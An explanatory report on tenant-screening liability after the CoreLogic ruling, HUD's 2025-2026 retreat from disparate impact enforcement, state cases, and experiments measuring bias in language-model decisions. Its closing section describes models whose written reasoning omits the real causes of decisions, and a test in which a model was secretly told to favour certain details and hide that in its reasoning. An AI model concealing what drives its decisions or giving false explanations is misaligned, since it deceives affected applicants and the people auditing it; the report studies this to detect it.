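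The last argument relied on the "cat's paw" theory, named after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), two supervisors who resented an employee's military reserve duty made complaints about him. An executive who didn't share their bias reviewed his file and fired him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could still be liable, because the supervisors' bias might have caused the firing even though someone else made the decision. The plaintiffs thought their case was stronger because the hospital executive had reviewed the employee's file, whereas nobody at WinnResidential looked at Arroyo's record before rejecting him.

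The Second Circuit responded that the theory applies when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit" for someone else's intent. In *Staub*, the supervisors' bias passed through the executive. Here, WinnResidential wrote the criteria that excluded Arroyo, and CrimSAFE applied them and sent back the result. This is the most convincing part of the ruling because it explains why CoreLogic could avoid liability even though the leasing agent exercised no judgment. The explanation depends on the landlord having written the criteria.

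### Why the fair housing group could not sue

The Connecticut Fair Housing Center had also sued on its own behalf. To have standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, an organization must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused. Bryant found in 2020 that the center had standing because CrimSAFE frustrated its mission and the center had spent resources responding.

For decades, courts had accepted this kind of argument based on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). In that case, a landlord directly interfered with a housing group's counseling and referral service by giving the group false information. In 2024 the Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, a case brought by medical groups over abortion pills, and held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing". The Second Circuit saw no difference between those groups and the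 center, which had investigated CoreLogic, helped applicants and revised its training courses. Five months after the oral argument, the center asked to drop its claims. The judges refused because dropping them would no longer have saved anyone any work, and they dismissed the center's appeal for lack of standing.

The claim about Black applicants ended when the center left the case, because the Arroyos are Latino and could not bring it. That claim had the stronger statistics, with a jail ratio of 3.6, compared with 1.03 for Latino applicants.

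The ruling also affects groups that test leasing chatbots. A group that pays for an investigation and then sues over its costs will probably lose in the Second Circuit, which covers Connecticut, New York and Vermont. A group that refers clients to apartments has a better argument if a chatbot's false answers disrupt its referrals, as in *Havens*. Otherwise, a group will need a plaintiff whom the software harmed.

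### Why SafeRent lost six days later

Six days after CoreLogic won the Connecticut trial, the company, by then renamed SafeRent, failed to get the Massachusetts housing claims dismissed. The rulings differ in large part because Judge Angel Kelley ruled on the complaint alone, while Bryant had heard ten days of evidence. A fairer comparison is with Bryant's 2020 ruling, in which she too thought a screening company could be responsible and let the case continue. SafeRent settled before a trial could test how much control its customers had.

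The two products also differed in who set the criteria. WinnResidential chose to count theft charges from the past three years. According to the plaintiffs, SafeRent's customers chose only the cutoff for a secret formula. If that is right, SafeRent controlled most of the first matter on the Second Circuit's list. The cat's paw argument would also be stronger, because the screening company, not the landlord, wrote the formula.

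Secret weights also make a landlord's discretion less useful. A manager can decide that a shoplifting charge is trivial, but has no reasons to evaluate when the report shows only a score of 440. Bryant relied on a similar distinction in her District of Connecticut ruling. A CrimSAFE customer's report could show "decline" in the credit section and "Record(s) Found" in the criminal section, and she took the contrast as evidence that the criminal result was not a decision. By that reasoning, a recommendation based on a score looks much more like a decision.

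The cases differ less clearly in whether landlords could overrule the software. One Massachusetts landlord told Mary Louis that it could not override her score, but another overrode Monica Douglas's score. WinnResidential's executives could have overruled CrimSAFE on the first day but took 14 months to do so. The Second Circuit considered whether WinnResidential could overrule the software, not how often it did. Massachusetts is in a different circuit, so a court there would not have to follow that approach.

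### The five matters and a screening agent

The Second Circuit ruled only on CrimSAFE, so applying its list to a screening agent is analysis rather than law. Suppose a landlord buys an agent from a screening company and writes a prompt telling it to reject anyone with an eviction judgment in the past five years, and otherwise to recommend people with a responsible rental history.

| Matter | CrimSAFE | Screening agent |
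|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The landlord chose the offenses and time limits | The landlord wrote the five-year rule, but the model interprets "responsible" |
| Access to records | The landlord chose who could see them | The landlord can open the documents, but staff may read only the agent's summary |
| Message | The landlord chose the wording | The model writes a new explanation each time |
| Next step | The landlord decided whether to investigate | The agent may ask for more documents or stop replying |
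| Final decision | The landlord | The landlord, unless the agent sends rejections by itself |

Now suppose an applicant has no eviction judgments, but a letter from her previous landlord mentions that she reported mold to the city. The agent recommends rejecting her because of "conflict with a former landlord", and the leasing office follows the recommendation. The landlord never asked the agent to penalize mold complaints. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, she could argue that this criterion came from outside the landlord's policy and that the landlord merely passed it on.

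The screening company would reply that the landlord chose a vague word and could have read the letter. This is partly right, since a landlord who gives an employee vague instructions is still responsible for the result. But the screening company may also be responsible, because it chose the model, probably added instructions that the landlord cannot see, and could have tested how the agent interprets common phrases. The developer of the underlying model is less directly involved and would have a better defense, particularly if it sells the same model for thousands of other uses.

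An auditor can find out how much of a decision comes from the landlord's words by running the same applications with different prompts and models. For example, suppose the landlord's prompt asks for "responsible rental history", and the auditor tests it on 100 applications without eviction judgments. One model recommends rejecting 20 and another recommends rejecting eight. The landlord then changes the phrase to "no unpaid rent", and both models recommend rejecting the same six. The original wording did not determine the 20 rejections, because another model given the same prompt recommended 12 fewer. With the clearer rule, the choice of model made no difference, and the results followed the landlord's instructions much as CrimSAFE's results followed the landlord's settings.

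This kind of test cannot show who is legally responsible. Arroyo would have passed the criminal check if CrimSAFE had not reported the shoplifting charge. He would also have passed if WinnResidential had set its limit for theft charges to one year instead of three. An experiment that changed one thing at a time would correctly identify both the report and the limit as causes of the rejection. The Second Circuit held that only one company's choices were close enough to the rejection to make a company legally responsible, so an audit also needs to record who controlled each setting, instruction and model that it varies.

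## Federal withdrawal and state enforcement, 2025 to 2026

Mikhail Arroyo's lawyers relied partly on a 2016 HUD document warning that landlords could not justify rejecting people for arrests without convictions. In September 2025, HUD (2025) listed that document among several that no longer express its lawyers' official opinion. By then the federal government had begun to abandon disparate impact enforcement in housing.

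The Fair Housing Act has not changed, so rejected applicants can still sue. States also have their own laws. In Washington, D.C., and Colorado, lawyers have challenged tenant screening under consumer protection and rental laws, some of which do not require proof of a racial disparity.

### How HUD changed course

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order can tell agencies which cases to bring and which of their own rules to reconsider, but it cannot amend a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

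HUD began by changing its case priorities. On September 16, 2025, John Gibbs, a senior official in its fair housing office, told staff to put intentional discrimination ahead of what he called "tenuous theories". Staff must also write a memo on the evidence and get senior approval before bringing a case, according to Calkins and Walz in *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, an article for the National Apartment Association, a landlords' trade group. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) quotes Gibbs as favoring cases about a "bona fide purchaser or renter". Testers only pose as renters, so cases that depend on them seem to be a low priority.

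The next day Gibbs issued HUD's *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (2025), which took effect immediately. The withdrawn documents included a 2024 memo on source-of-income testing, which had allowed state and local agencies to spend federal money testing whether landlords accept vouchers.

It is less clear whether HUD withdrew the guidance most relevant to screening companies. On April 29, 2024, HUD issued one document on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant screening and another on digital advertising. HUD's official list of withdrawals includes the advertising guidance. Calkins and Walz write that HUD also withdrew the guidance on background screening, but that brings their list to nine documents, and Orrick counts eight. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, describes the screening item as guidance on criminal records, which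 would be a different document, issued in 2022. Calkins and Walz may have confused the two. Whether or not HUD withdrew it, the screening guidance has little practical force if HUD no longer brings the cases it describes.

In November 2025, HUD Secretary Scott Turner rescinded three documents on criminal records, including a 2015 notice against using arrest records in federally assisted housing, according to CARH, a trade group for affordable rural housing. Turner told public housing authorities and owners of assisted housing that they had "broad discretion" to screen applicants, including for past criminal activity.

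Enforcement fell sharply. The National Fair Housing Alliance cites a New York Times report from September 2025 that HUD's fair housing office had shrunk from 22 lawyers to six. HUD had issued four formal charges of discrimination that year, compared with an average of 35 in earlier years. The remaining three months are unlikely to have closed that gap.

### Whether HUD has repealed its rule

On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed to delete the regulation that sets out the three-step test. The regulation was still in force on July 9, according to *Discriminatory effect prohibited* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, although the headline of Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) suggests that it had already been repealed. On August 10, HUD added a second proposal, about organizations that receive its funds, and took further comments until October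 9. As of early December 2026, HUD does not appear to have made the repeal final.

HUD has changed the regulation before. It adopted the regulation in 2013 and replaced it in 2020 with a version more favorable to defendants, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked that version before it took effect. HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

A final repeal would leave the Fair Housing Act and *Inclusive Communities* in place. Lehman (2026) points out in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that HUD does not claim disparate impact liability is invalid. Calkins and Walz tell landlords that private plaintiffs can keep bringing these claims, and that state and local fair housing laws typically allow them too. The CFPB went further on lending with a final rule in April 2026 that ends the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to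 Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). HUD cannot do the same for housing, because the Supreme Court has already decided that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

Lehman expects courts to rely more on the precedents of their own circuits, so they could allow a screening rule in one state and reject the same rule in another. She also expects the cases to become more expensive, which would discourage lawyers from representing poor tenants.

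Removing the regulation could hurt some landlords, because a court with no precedent on the question could then make the defendant prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, as the trial judge in *Inclusive Communities* did.

### The case for repeal

HUD's fullest argument against disparate impact appears in the August proposal. That proposal concerns Title VI, a separate law against race discrimination by recipients of federal money, but its reasoning also applies to housing. HUD argues that an organization that doesn't know whether its rules produce a racial gap has to sort people by race to find out. If it finds a gap, it has a strong incentive to close it, and the easiest way may be to treat people differently by race, which is illegal. HUD concludes that the law seems "to both forbid and require the same conduct".

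The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC, 2026), a conservative research group, adds a moral objection, arguing that landlords should have to treat people equally but not produce equal outcomes. It also argues that the text of the Fair Housing Act does not authorize disparate impact claims, an argument that five Supreme Court justices rejected in 2015.

The argument about incentives is stronger than the argument about the text. Suppose a company uses a credit score cutoff that gives an approval ratio of 0.75 for Black applicants. Its lawyers want at least 0.80, so it lowers the cutoff ten points at a time until the ratio is high enough. Every applicant faces the same cutoff, but the company chose it entirely for its racial result, without estimating how much more rent would go unpaid.

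Another company might compare several rules and switch to one that predicts missed rent equally well with a smaller racial gap. This company also looked at race, but HUD's objection is much weaker here because the new rule is at least as good for the landlord as the old one. The three-step test involves this kind of comparison, since an alternative has to serve the landlord's interest. But adjusting a cutoff costs less than validating a new rule, so a company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits may well do that instead, a concern similar to the Supreme Court's worry about quotas.

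HUD exaggerates when it writes that its rules impose "a presumption of unlawful discrimination when any variance in outcomes exists". The text published by eCFR contains no such presumption, because the first of its three steps puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. HUD is on firmer ground when it calls the regulation out of date. The current text essentially dates from 2013, so it does not mention the limits that the Supreme Court described in 2015. The National Fair Housing Alliance answers that leading scholars consider the regulation consistent with the Court's ruling. It may be, but a landlord who read only the regulation would not learn about the Court's "robust causality" requirement.

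HUD also relies on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. HUD concludes that it should leave disparate impact to the courts. The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that judges may still consult an agency's view. The Alliance also notes that HUD is keeping nearly all its other regulations interpreting the Fair Housing Act, although the same reasoning would apply to them.

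### The case for keeping the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance mainly argues that bad rules can last for years if nobody has to justify them. For example, many mortgage lenders once refused to lend on row houses because swindlers had sold some at inflated prices with fraudulent appraisals. Row houses are common in cities with large Black populations, so the policy excluded many qualified Black borrowers. Lenders kept it after the fraud had stopped and dropped it only when they faced disparate impact complaints at HUD. No one had to prove that the lenders disliked Black borrowers, and the change also helped white buyers of row houses.

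Automated screening makes intent harder to prove. A company can keep its formula secret, and perhaps nobody there intended the result. An applicant who had to prove intent would then have almost no evidence of it, however large the disparity.

The Alliance also argues that fairness and accuracy can improve together. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, revised its automated underwriting system under pressure from regulators. Between 1995 and 2000, the share of Black borrowers the system approved rose from 23 to 54 percent, while its risk predictions became more accurate. This is good evidence that the original system rejected people unnecessarily. We can't tell how much of the increase came from the revisions, because the applicants and the economy also changed during those years. Tenant screening companies might not find improvements as large.

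These examples support having someone examine neutral rules, but courts could do that without a HUD regulation. The Alliance therefore needs a further argument, which it can base on HUD's own conduct. Under the Fair Housing Act, HUD "shall" investigate discrimination complaints, which people can file without a lawyer. If HUD sets aside disparate impact complaints, an applicant who cannot afford to sue may never get a decision. Turner described the January proposal as a way to end HUD's use of the theory, which goes beyond leaving its interpretation to judges.

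### HUD's pressure on states and nonprofits

HUD also pays state and local agencies to investigate housing complaints. In 2024 these agencies handled 6,758, roughly four times as many as HUD itself. Under HUD's new conditions, quoted by the National Fair Housing Alliance, they "shall not issue findings utilizing disparate-impact liability". HUD also bars private fair housing groups from spending their HUD grants on disparate impact claims.

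HUD also warned that an agency could lose its federal certification if local law grants rights that federal law does not. One such right is Massachusetts' protection for voucher holders, which gave Mary Louis a direct claim against SafeRent. On March 16, 2026, sixteen attorneys general sued HUD in California over the threats to withhold funding. They argue that HUD's guidance violates the Constitution's Spending Clause and the law on how federal agencies change their rules, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Fair Housing Laws*.

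The private groups have had one success in court. In August 2026 a federal judge blocked an overhaul of HUD's grants that would have defunded more than 100 of them, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026). By then the earlier cuts had probably reduced the number of cases. The Alliance counted 20,805 housing complaints handled by private groups and the Department of Justice in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. People had fewer places to take a complaint, so the drop does not mean that discrimination declined.

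In September, fourteen attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil rights protections still apply in housing and that their offices will keep enforcing them. The National Fair Housing Alliance welcomed the guidance in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). The guidance creates no new duties for screening companies, but HUD's withdrawal does not necessarily make a disparate impact case unlikely for a landlord in one of those states.

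### A consumer protection case against RentGrow

In October 2024, the National Association of Consumer Advocates (NACA), a nonprofit, sued RentGrow under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law. RentGrow is the screening company that the FTC accused in 2026 of listing the same records several times. EPIC, a privacy group that represents NACA, gives the plaintiff's account of the lawsuit on its case page, *NACA v. RentGrow*.

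RentGrow buys records from the credit bureaus and from data brokers such as LexisNexis. NACA alleges that the company does not vet these records or monitor its reports for errors and bias, and that it misleads landlords and consumers about how reliable the reports are. NACA also argues that eviction records, criminal records and address histories reflect past discrimination, and that using them can itself be an unfair trade practice.

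Since 2018 the D.C. Housing Authority has used RentGrow to screen people for public housing and its voucher program, so a bad report could affect whether someone gets help with the rent as well as whether they get a particular apartment.

RentGrow moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to the D.C. Superior Court in May 2025. On November 21, that court refused to dismiss the claims against RentGrow and decided three points in NACA's favor.

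- **NACA can sue without naming an injured tenant.** D.C. law lets a nonprofit bring a case "on behalf of the general public". The Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no such option in federal court, where the Second Circuit dismissed its appeal for lack of standing.
- **RentGrow counts as a "merchant".** The law covers RentGrow even though it sells its reports to landlords and not to the tenants they describe.
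- **The Fair Credit Reporting Act does not block the claims.** RentGrow had argued that the federal law displaced the local one.

The court dismissed the claims against RentGrow's parent company, Yardi, on jurisdictional grounds. It did not decide whether any report was wrong or biased. The case could now proceed to discovery, in which NACA can demand documents and data from RentGrow, and eventually to trial.

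Consumer protection law may make part of the case easier to prove. According to EPIC, RentGrow markets its service as a way to evaluate applicants under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and "all other applicable laws and regulations". NACA could try to show that such a statement misleads landlords because RentGrow never checked its reports for bias. NACA wouldn't need to compare approval rates by race for this claim, though it probably would for its claim about discriminatory outcomes. It also wouldn't have to trace a particular rejection to RentGrow, so CoreLogic's defense that the landlord made the decision would be less useful.

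The disadvantage is that a company can correct a misleading statement by changing its marketing without changing its reports. But NACA has asked the court to stop the screening service until RentGrow fixes the errors and biases.

### Colorado's settlement over old criminal records

Colorado's Rental Application Fairness Act is more direct. It forbids landlords from considering arrests that did not lead to a conviction or, with some exceptions, convictions more than five years old. It would have covered both Arroyo's pending shoplifting charge and the six-year-old misdemeanor of Ruth, the hypothetical applicant, without either of them needing statistics about race.

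In September 2026, Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser announced a settlement with Avail Property Management and PK Management, which managed nearly 4,000 apartments in the state. Many were in affordable housing communities, including some for older people. The companies used an outside screening service. The complaint alleged that they rejected applicants over arrests, deferred judgments and old convictions, some from more than 20 years earlier (Colorado Attorney General, *Attorney General Weiser secures settlement protecting renters from illegal tenant screening practices*, 2026).

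The settlement resolved these allegations without a trial, and still needed a court's approval when Weiser announced it. It requires the two companies to:

- stop considering arrests, pending charges and convictions that the law puts off limits
- revise their screening policies and the materials they give applicants
- review the screening service's recommendations instead of relying on them automatically
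- send the attorney general annual compliance reports for two years
- pay $300,000 for legal fees, enforcement and consumer education

The payment is about $75 per apartment, and its listed purposes do not include compensating rejected applicants. The duty to review recommendations may matter more. In the CoreLogic case, the leasing agent could not see the record behind the result, and CoreLogic was not held liable because the landlord controlled the process. Colorado instead held the landlord's side responsible for how it used a vendor's result. Weiser said that landlords who hire a screening company must still follow the law.

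A manager cannot properly review a recommendation if the screening service sends only a score. If the service recommends rejecting Ruth without giving a reason, the manager would have to see her criminal record to tell whether her old misdemeanor counted, and the manager is not allowed to consider that record. The service could solve this by removing banned records first and then listing the reasons that remain. For a product like CrimSAFE, this would take only a few settings, such as excluding charges and looking back five years for convictions.

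### Banning an input or testing the outcomes

Colorado's law bans an input to the screening decision, which is much easier to enforce than disparate impact law's test of outcomes. If an investigator finds a 20-year-old conviction given as the reason for a rejection, that one file is strong evidence. The investigator doesn't need to know the applicant's race or collect enough cases to compare groups. A ban is therefore useful even against a landlord with only a dozen apartments, for whom an approval ratio would mean little.

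A ban on one input is weak because another input can carry the same information. In a hypothetical case, a landlord used to reject everyone with a conviction more than five years old. After the ban, the landlord instead rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their rental history. People who have been in prison often have such a gap, but so do people who lived with their parents.

| | Applicants | Rejected under the old rule | Rejected under the new rule |
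|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with an old conviction | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Black, without one | 340 | 0 | 34 |
| White, with an old conviction | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| White, without one | 560 | 0 | 56 |

The landlord no longer uses convictions, so an investigator looking for them in the files would find nothing wrong. But the new rule still rejects 60 percent of the 100 people the ban was meant to protect, compared with 10 percent of everyone else.

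A test of racial outcomes would not clearly catch this either. The old rule rejected 15 percent of Black applicants and 6.7 percent of white applicants. The new rule rejects 17.5 percent and 13.3 percent, so the racial gap has narrowed, mostly because the landlord now rejects more white applicants. To detect the substitution, an auditor would have to compare applicants with and without old convictions. That requires criminal records that the landlord may no longer consider, so someone else would have to hold them for testing.

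Outcome tests are better at catching proxies that legislators didn't anticipate. If a score weighs the language of an application form, a ban on using old convictions won't address it, but comparing approval rates may reveal the effect. Landlords can evade outcome tests too. A landlord who discourages voucher holders from applying keeps them out of the comparison. Another could keep an unjustified conviction rule and relax the credit cutoff until overall approval rates matched. Under Colorado's law, that conviction rule would be illegal even if the rates matched.

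Input bans also become harder to apply when a screening agent reads documents. In a conventional report, the screening company can delete the field that contains an old conviction. But a former landlord might write in a reference letter that an applicant "has turned her life around since her conviction". The agent would then have information about the conviction even if the criminal record section were empty. Someone would have to remove the sentence before the agent read the letter, or test whether the agent's recommendation changed without it.

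## What experiments show about language models deciding on people, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models by changing one detail in an application, usually the person's name or stated race, and checking whether the decision changes.

Most of the experiments concern jobs and loans, and only a few concern renting. Their results conflict. In recent studies that change a person's name or state their race, the gaps between groups are mostly small and often favor Black applicants and women. But some mortgage experiments found large gaps against Black or Hispanic applicants, including one that changed only the neighborhood.

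### Renting

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, asked 18 models to rate an application for a one-bedroom apartment at $1,500 a month. Every applicant earned $60,000 a year, had a credit score of 680 and good references, and had no missed rent or evictions in the past five years. The applications differed only in the person's citizenship, education and a one-sentence description, such as "young White man". Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, for a total of 5,760 ratings.

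On a scale from 0 to 100, Black applicants scored 1.6 points higher than white applicants on average, and women scored 0.7 points higher than men. All 18 models favored Black applicants. White men without a degree had the lowest average, 86.6, and Black women with a degree had the highest, 90.2.

Whether a gap like this matters depends on how the landlord uses the score. If everyone above 80 gets an apartment, both averages are well above the cutoff. If 20 people want one apartment and it goes to the highest scorer, a point or two could decide who gets it.

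The experiment also differs from real screening. The applicant was strong, so the ratings are weak evidence about borderline cases like Ruth's. The prompt included the applicant's race, which rental applications normally don't, and it didn't mention a housing voucher.

*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) did include vouchers, but it studied advice to renters instead of decisions about them. Three models were each given up to 120 real New York listings at a time and recommended apartments to invented renters. Lo varied the renter's name and whether the renter mentioned a voucher. Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant difference. In the exception, mentioning a voucher led Claude Opus 5 to recommend slightly cheaper apartments. The models often overlooked cheaper apartments with shorter commutes, but they did so about equally for all the renters.

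The fixed list probably helped, since an earlier audit without listings found that GPT-4 steered people toward different neighborhoods by race. In that audit, which Lo describes, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in ten large cities. Its recommendations to people who didn't mention their race most closely resembled those it gave white people, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026).

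None of these studies tests the question at the center of the SafeRent case. We don't know whether a model told that an applicant has a housing voucher counts it as reliable income, ignores it, or treats it as a sign of a risky tenant.

### Mortgages

Mortgage experiments have found the clearest evidence of bias against Black applicants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) varied the applicant's stated race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with the same finances. With GPT-4, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant's to have the same chance of approval, according to National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*.

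The racial gap was largest for risky loans and low credit scores. This makes sense because a model will approve an excellent application whatever the applicant's race, while a small bias can change the result for a borderline one. Telling the model to be unbiased nearly eliminated the approval gap. A later version, Bowen, Stein and colleagues' *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), also signaled race through names and locations and found disparities in the same direction across several generations of models.

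In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They had four small open models judge each application twice, once with a description of the real neighborhood and once with a description of a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, and neither version mentioned the applicant's race.

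Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7 percent of the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, but 34.0 percent of the same applications when the neighborhood was white. Its gap in denial rates averaged 12 percentage points across five states and three groups. The gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama trained for finance, 4.1 for Qwen2.5, and 0.6 for Mistral.

Instructions to be fair were much less effective than in the earlier mortgage study. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighborhood reduced its gap from 12 points to 5.6. The same instruction slightly increased Qwen's gap, and a general reminder to obey the lending laws increased it from 4.1 points to 6.8.

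The 20-point gap is not a good estimate for a screening agent in 2026, because the four models are far weaker than current commercial ones. The prompt also left out the applicant's credit score and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighborhood. And it stated the percentage of minority residents, whereas a model that sees only a street address would need to know something about the area to react the same way. Still, three of the four models judged the same person, with the same income and debts, less favorably because of the neighborhood figures.

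### Hiring

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, set the pattern for many later tests. They varied a person's demographic traits across 70 kinds of decision, including rental applications. Unlike in the mortgage studies, the model favored people identified in the prompt as non-white or as women. An instruction not to discriminate largely removed the gaps.

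In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in a more realistic prompt. They gave models real résumés with the names changed to signal race and sex, and always included an instruction against bias. With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

The researchers then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favored Black candidates over white ones. The models also favored women over men, usually by a smaller margin.

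Other changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to reason in writing before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was responsible, but removing it made little difference.

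This matters for renting because landlords add similar details to their prompts. A company might test its agent with a bare prompt and find no gap, but a landlord could then add a description of the building's "community" or ask for only the strongest applicants. Only another test would show whether the original result still held.

Newer models have done well in simple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and emergency medicine, and used names to signal race and sex. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with white names, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. For those applications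 and prompts, this rules out a gap of one point or more with reasonable confidence.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found small gaps in four of 34 tests of Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. All four were in hiring, and names associated with white men scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one test, Claude Sonnet advanced 50 percent of candidates with white men's names and 65 percent of those with Black women's names, but the test used only 24 invented profiles, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Vohra and Ravikiran took their profiles from the same project, so the two studies are not fully independent.

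### What a model can infer from a file

Many ordinary details in an application can act as proxies. Most of them also mean something else, which makes the experiments hard to interpret.

| Detail in the file | What a model could infer | What else the detail could suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Race, sex or national origin | Social class |
| Address | Race, from who lives in the area | Local incomes and property values |
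| Historically Black college | Race | Type and quality of education |
| Writing style | Race or national origin | Education, or care taken over the application |
| Housing voucher | Race or disability | Low income, and an agency that pays part of the rent |

Models differ in how readily they make these inferences. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how often models identified a user as Black. GPT-5.2 did so 99 percent of the time when the user stated it, but only 9 to 36 percent of the time from a name and about 10 percent from dialect. By contrast, Morla and colleagues found almost perfect recognition when they tested whether their names conveyed the intended race. The two studies probably asked different questions, since it is easier to say which race a name suggests than to guess a user's race from a conversation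 that includes a name.

A detail can be harmful even if its recognition rate is low, because a model might react to a way of writing without connecting it to a race. According to Chupilkin, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models judged people who wrote in African American English more harshly, even though the same models described Black people favorably when the prompt mentioned race directly.

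*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found related effects in loan applications. Three of seven models had approval rates 2 to 5 percentage points higher when the text suggested good English, and two of those three also favored a formal tone, by 3 to 4 points. The same problem could easily arise in tenant screening. If an applicant explains an old debt in her second language, a model might recommend rejecting her partly because of her English, which can be a proxy for national origin, a protected trait.

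### Testing whether the inference matters

Asking a model to guess someone's race shows what it can infer, but not whether it uses that inference to make decisions. If changing a detail about the person changes the decision, the auditor still has to work out which of the things that detail implies caused the change.

Suppose a reference letter mentions that the applicant volunteers at a mosque. An auditor runs 200 applications with "mosque" and again with "church". In 20 cases the model accepts only the church volunteer, and in four it accepts only the mosque volunteer, so it is probably responding to something about the mosque. The auditor then replaces "church" with "chess club", and the few decisions that change are evenly split between acceptances and rejections. So the model isn't favoring church volunteers over other volunteers, and the most likely explanation is that it penalizes Muslims.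 The auditor could test this further by signaling the same religion in other ways, such as through a charity or a holiday.

Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college alumni group. Models favored candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The researchers chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities, but the models might still have responded to something about the colleges other than race.

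They got better evidence by editing the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to define a direction, *u*, with length 1. They then changed each list of numbers *v* as follows:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

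Here *v* · *u* measures how far *v* points along the race direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. If *v* · *u* is 5 and *b* is 2, the edit subtracts 3 along that direction, which leaves 2. Every text ends up at the midpoint on this measure, whatever race the text suggests. They made the same edit for gender.

The researchers found the race direction using invented scenarios that had nothing to do with colleges, but the edit still reduced the gap between colleges. In this experiment and a related one, gaps of up to 7.6 points mostly fell below 2.5. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race, but it isn't conclusive, because the same direction might also carry other information, such as class. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a landlord using a commercial model won't have.

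### Omitted causes and false explanations

A screening agent's explanation of its recommendation can mislead in two ways. It can leave out something that changed the decision (an omitted cause), or it can give a reason that is untrue or had no effect on the decision (a false explanation).

Suppose an agent marks Ruth down for having a voucher and writes that her income is low. Her income is low, so the statement is true, but it leaves out the voucher. If the agent instead writes that she has a history of evictions and she has none, the explanation is false. Checking her file would reveal the false statement but not the omission.

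There is strong evidence that models' written reasoning omits causes of their decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

Arcuschin and colleagues searched systematically for details that affected a model's decisions but were missing from its explanations. One model read a sample of applications and proposed details that might matter. The researchers then had a model add or remove each detail and counted how often the decision changed. They classified a detail as an unmentioned bias if it significantly affected decisions but the deciding model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

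Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12 percent of the cases where the decision changed. Someone who read only one of the explanations would probably find it reasonable, since the ratio is a real fact about the applicant and a legitimate concern.

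To check their method, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize certain details and to hide this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases. But it can only detect bias involving details that a person or model has proposed testing, which is the same weakness as with Ruth's voucher.

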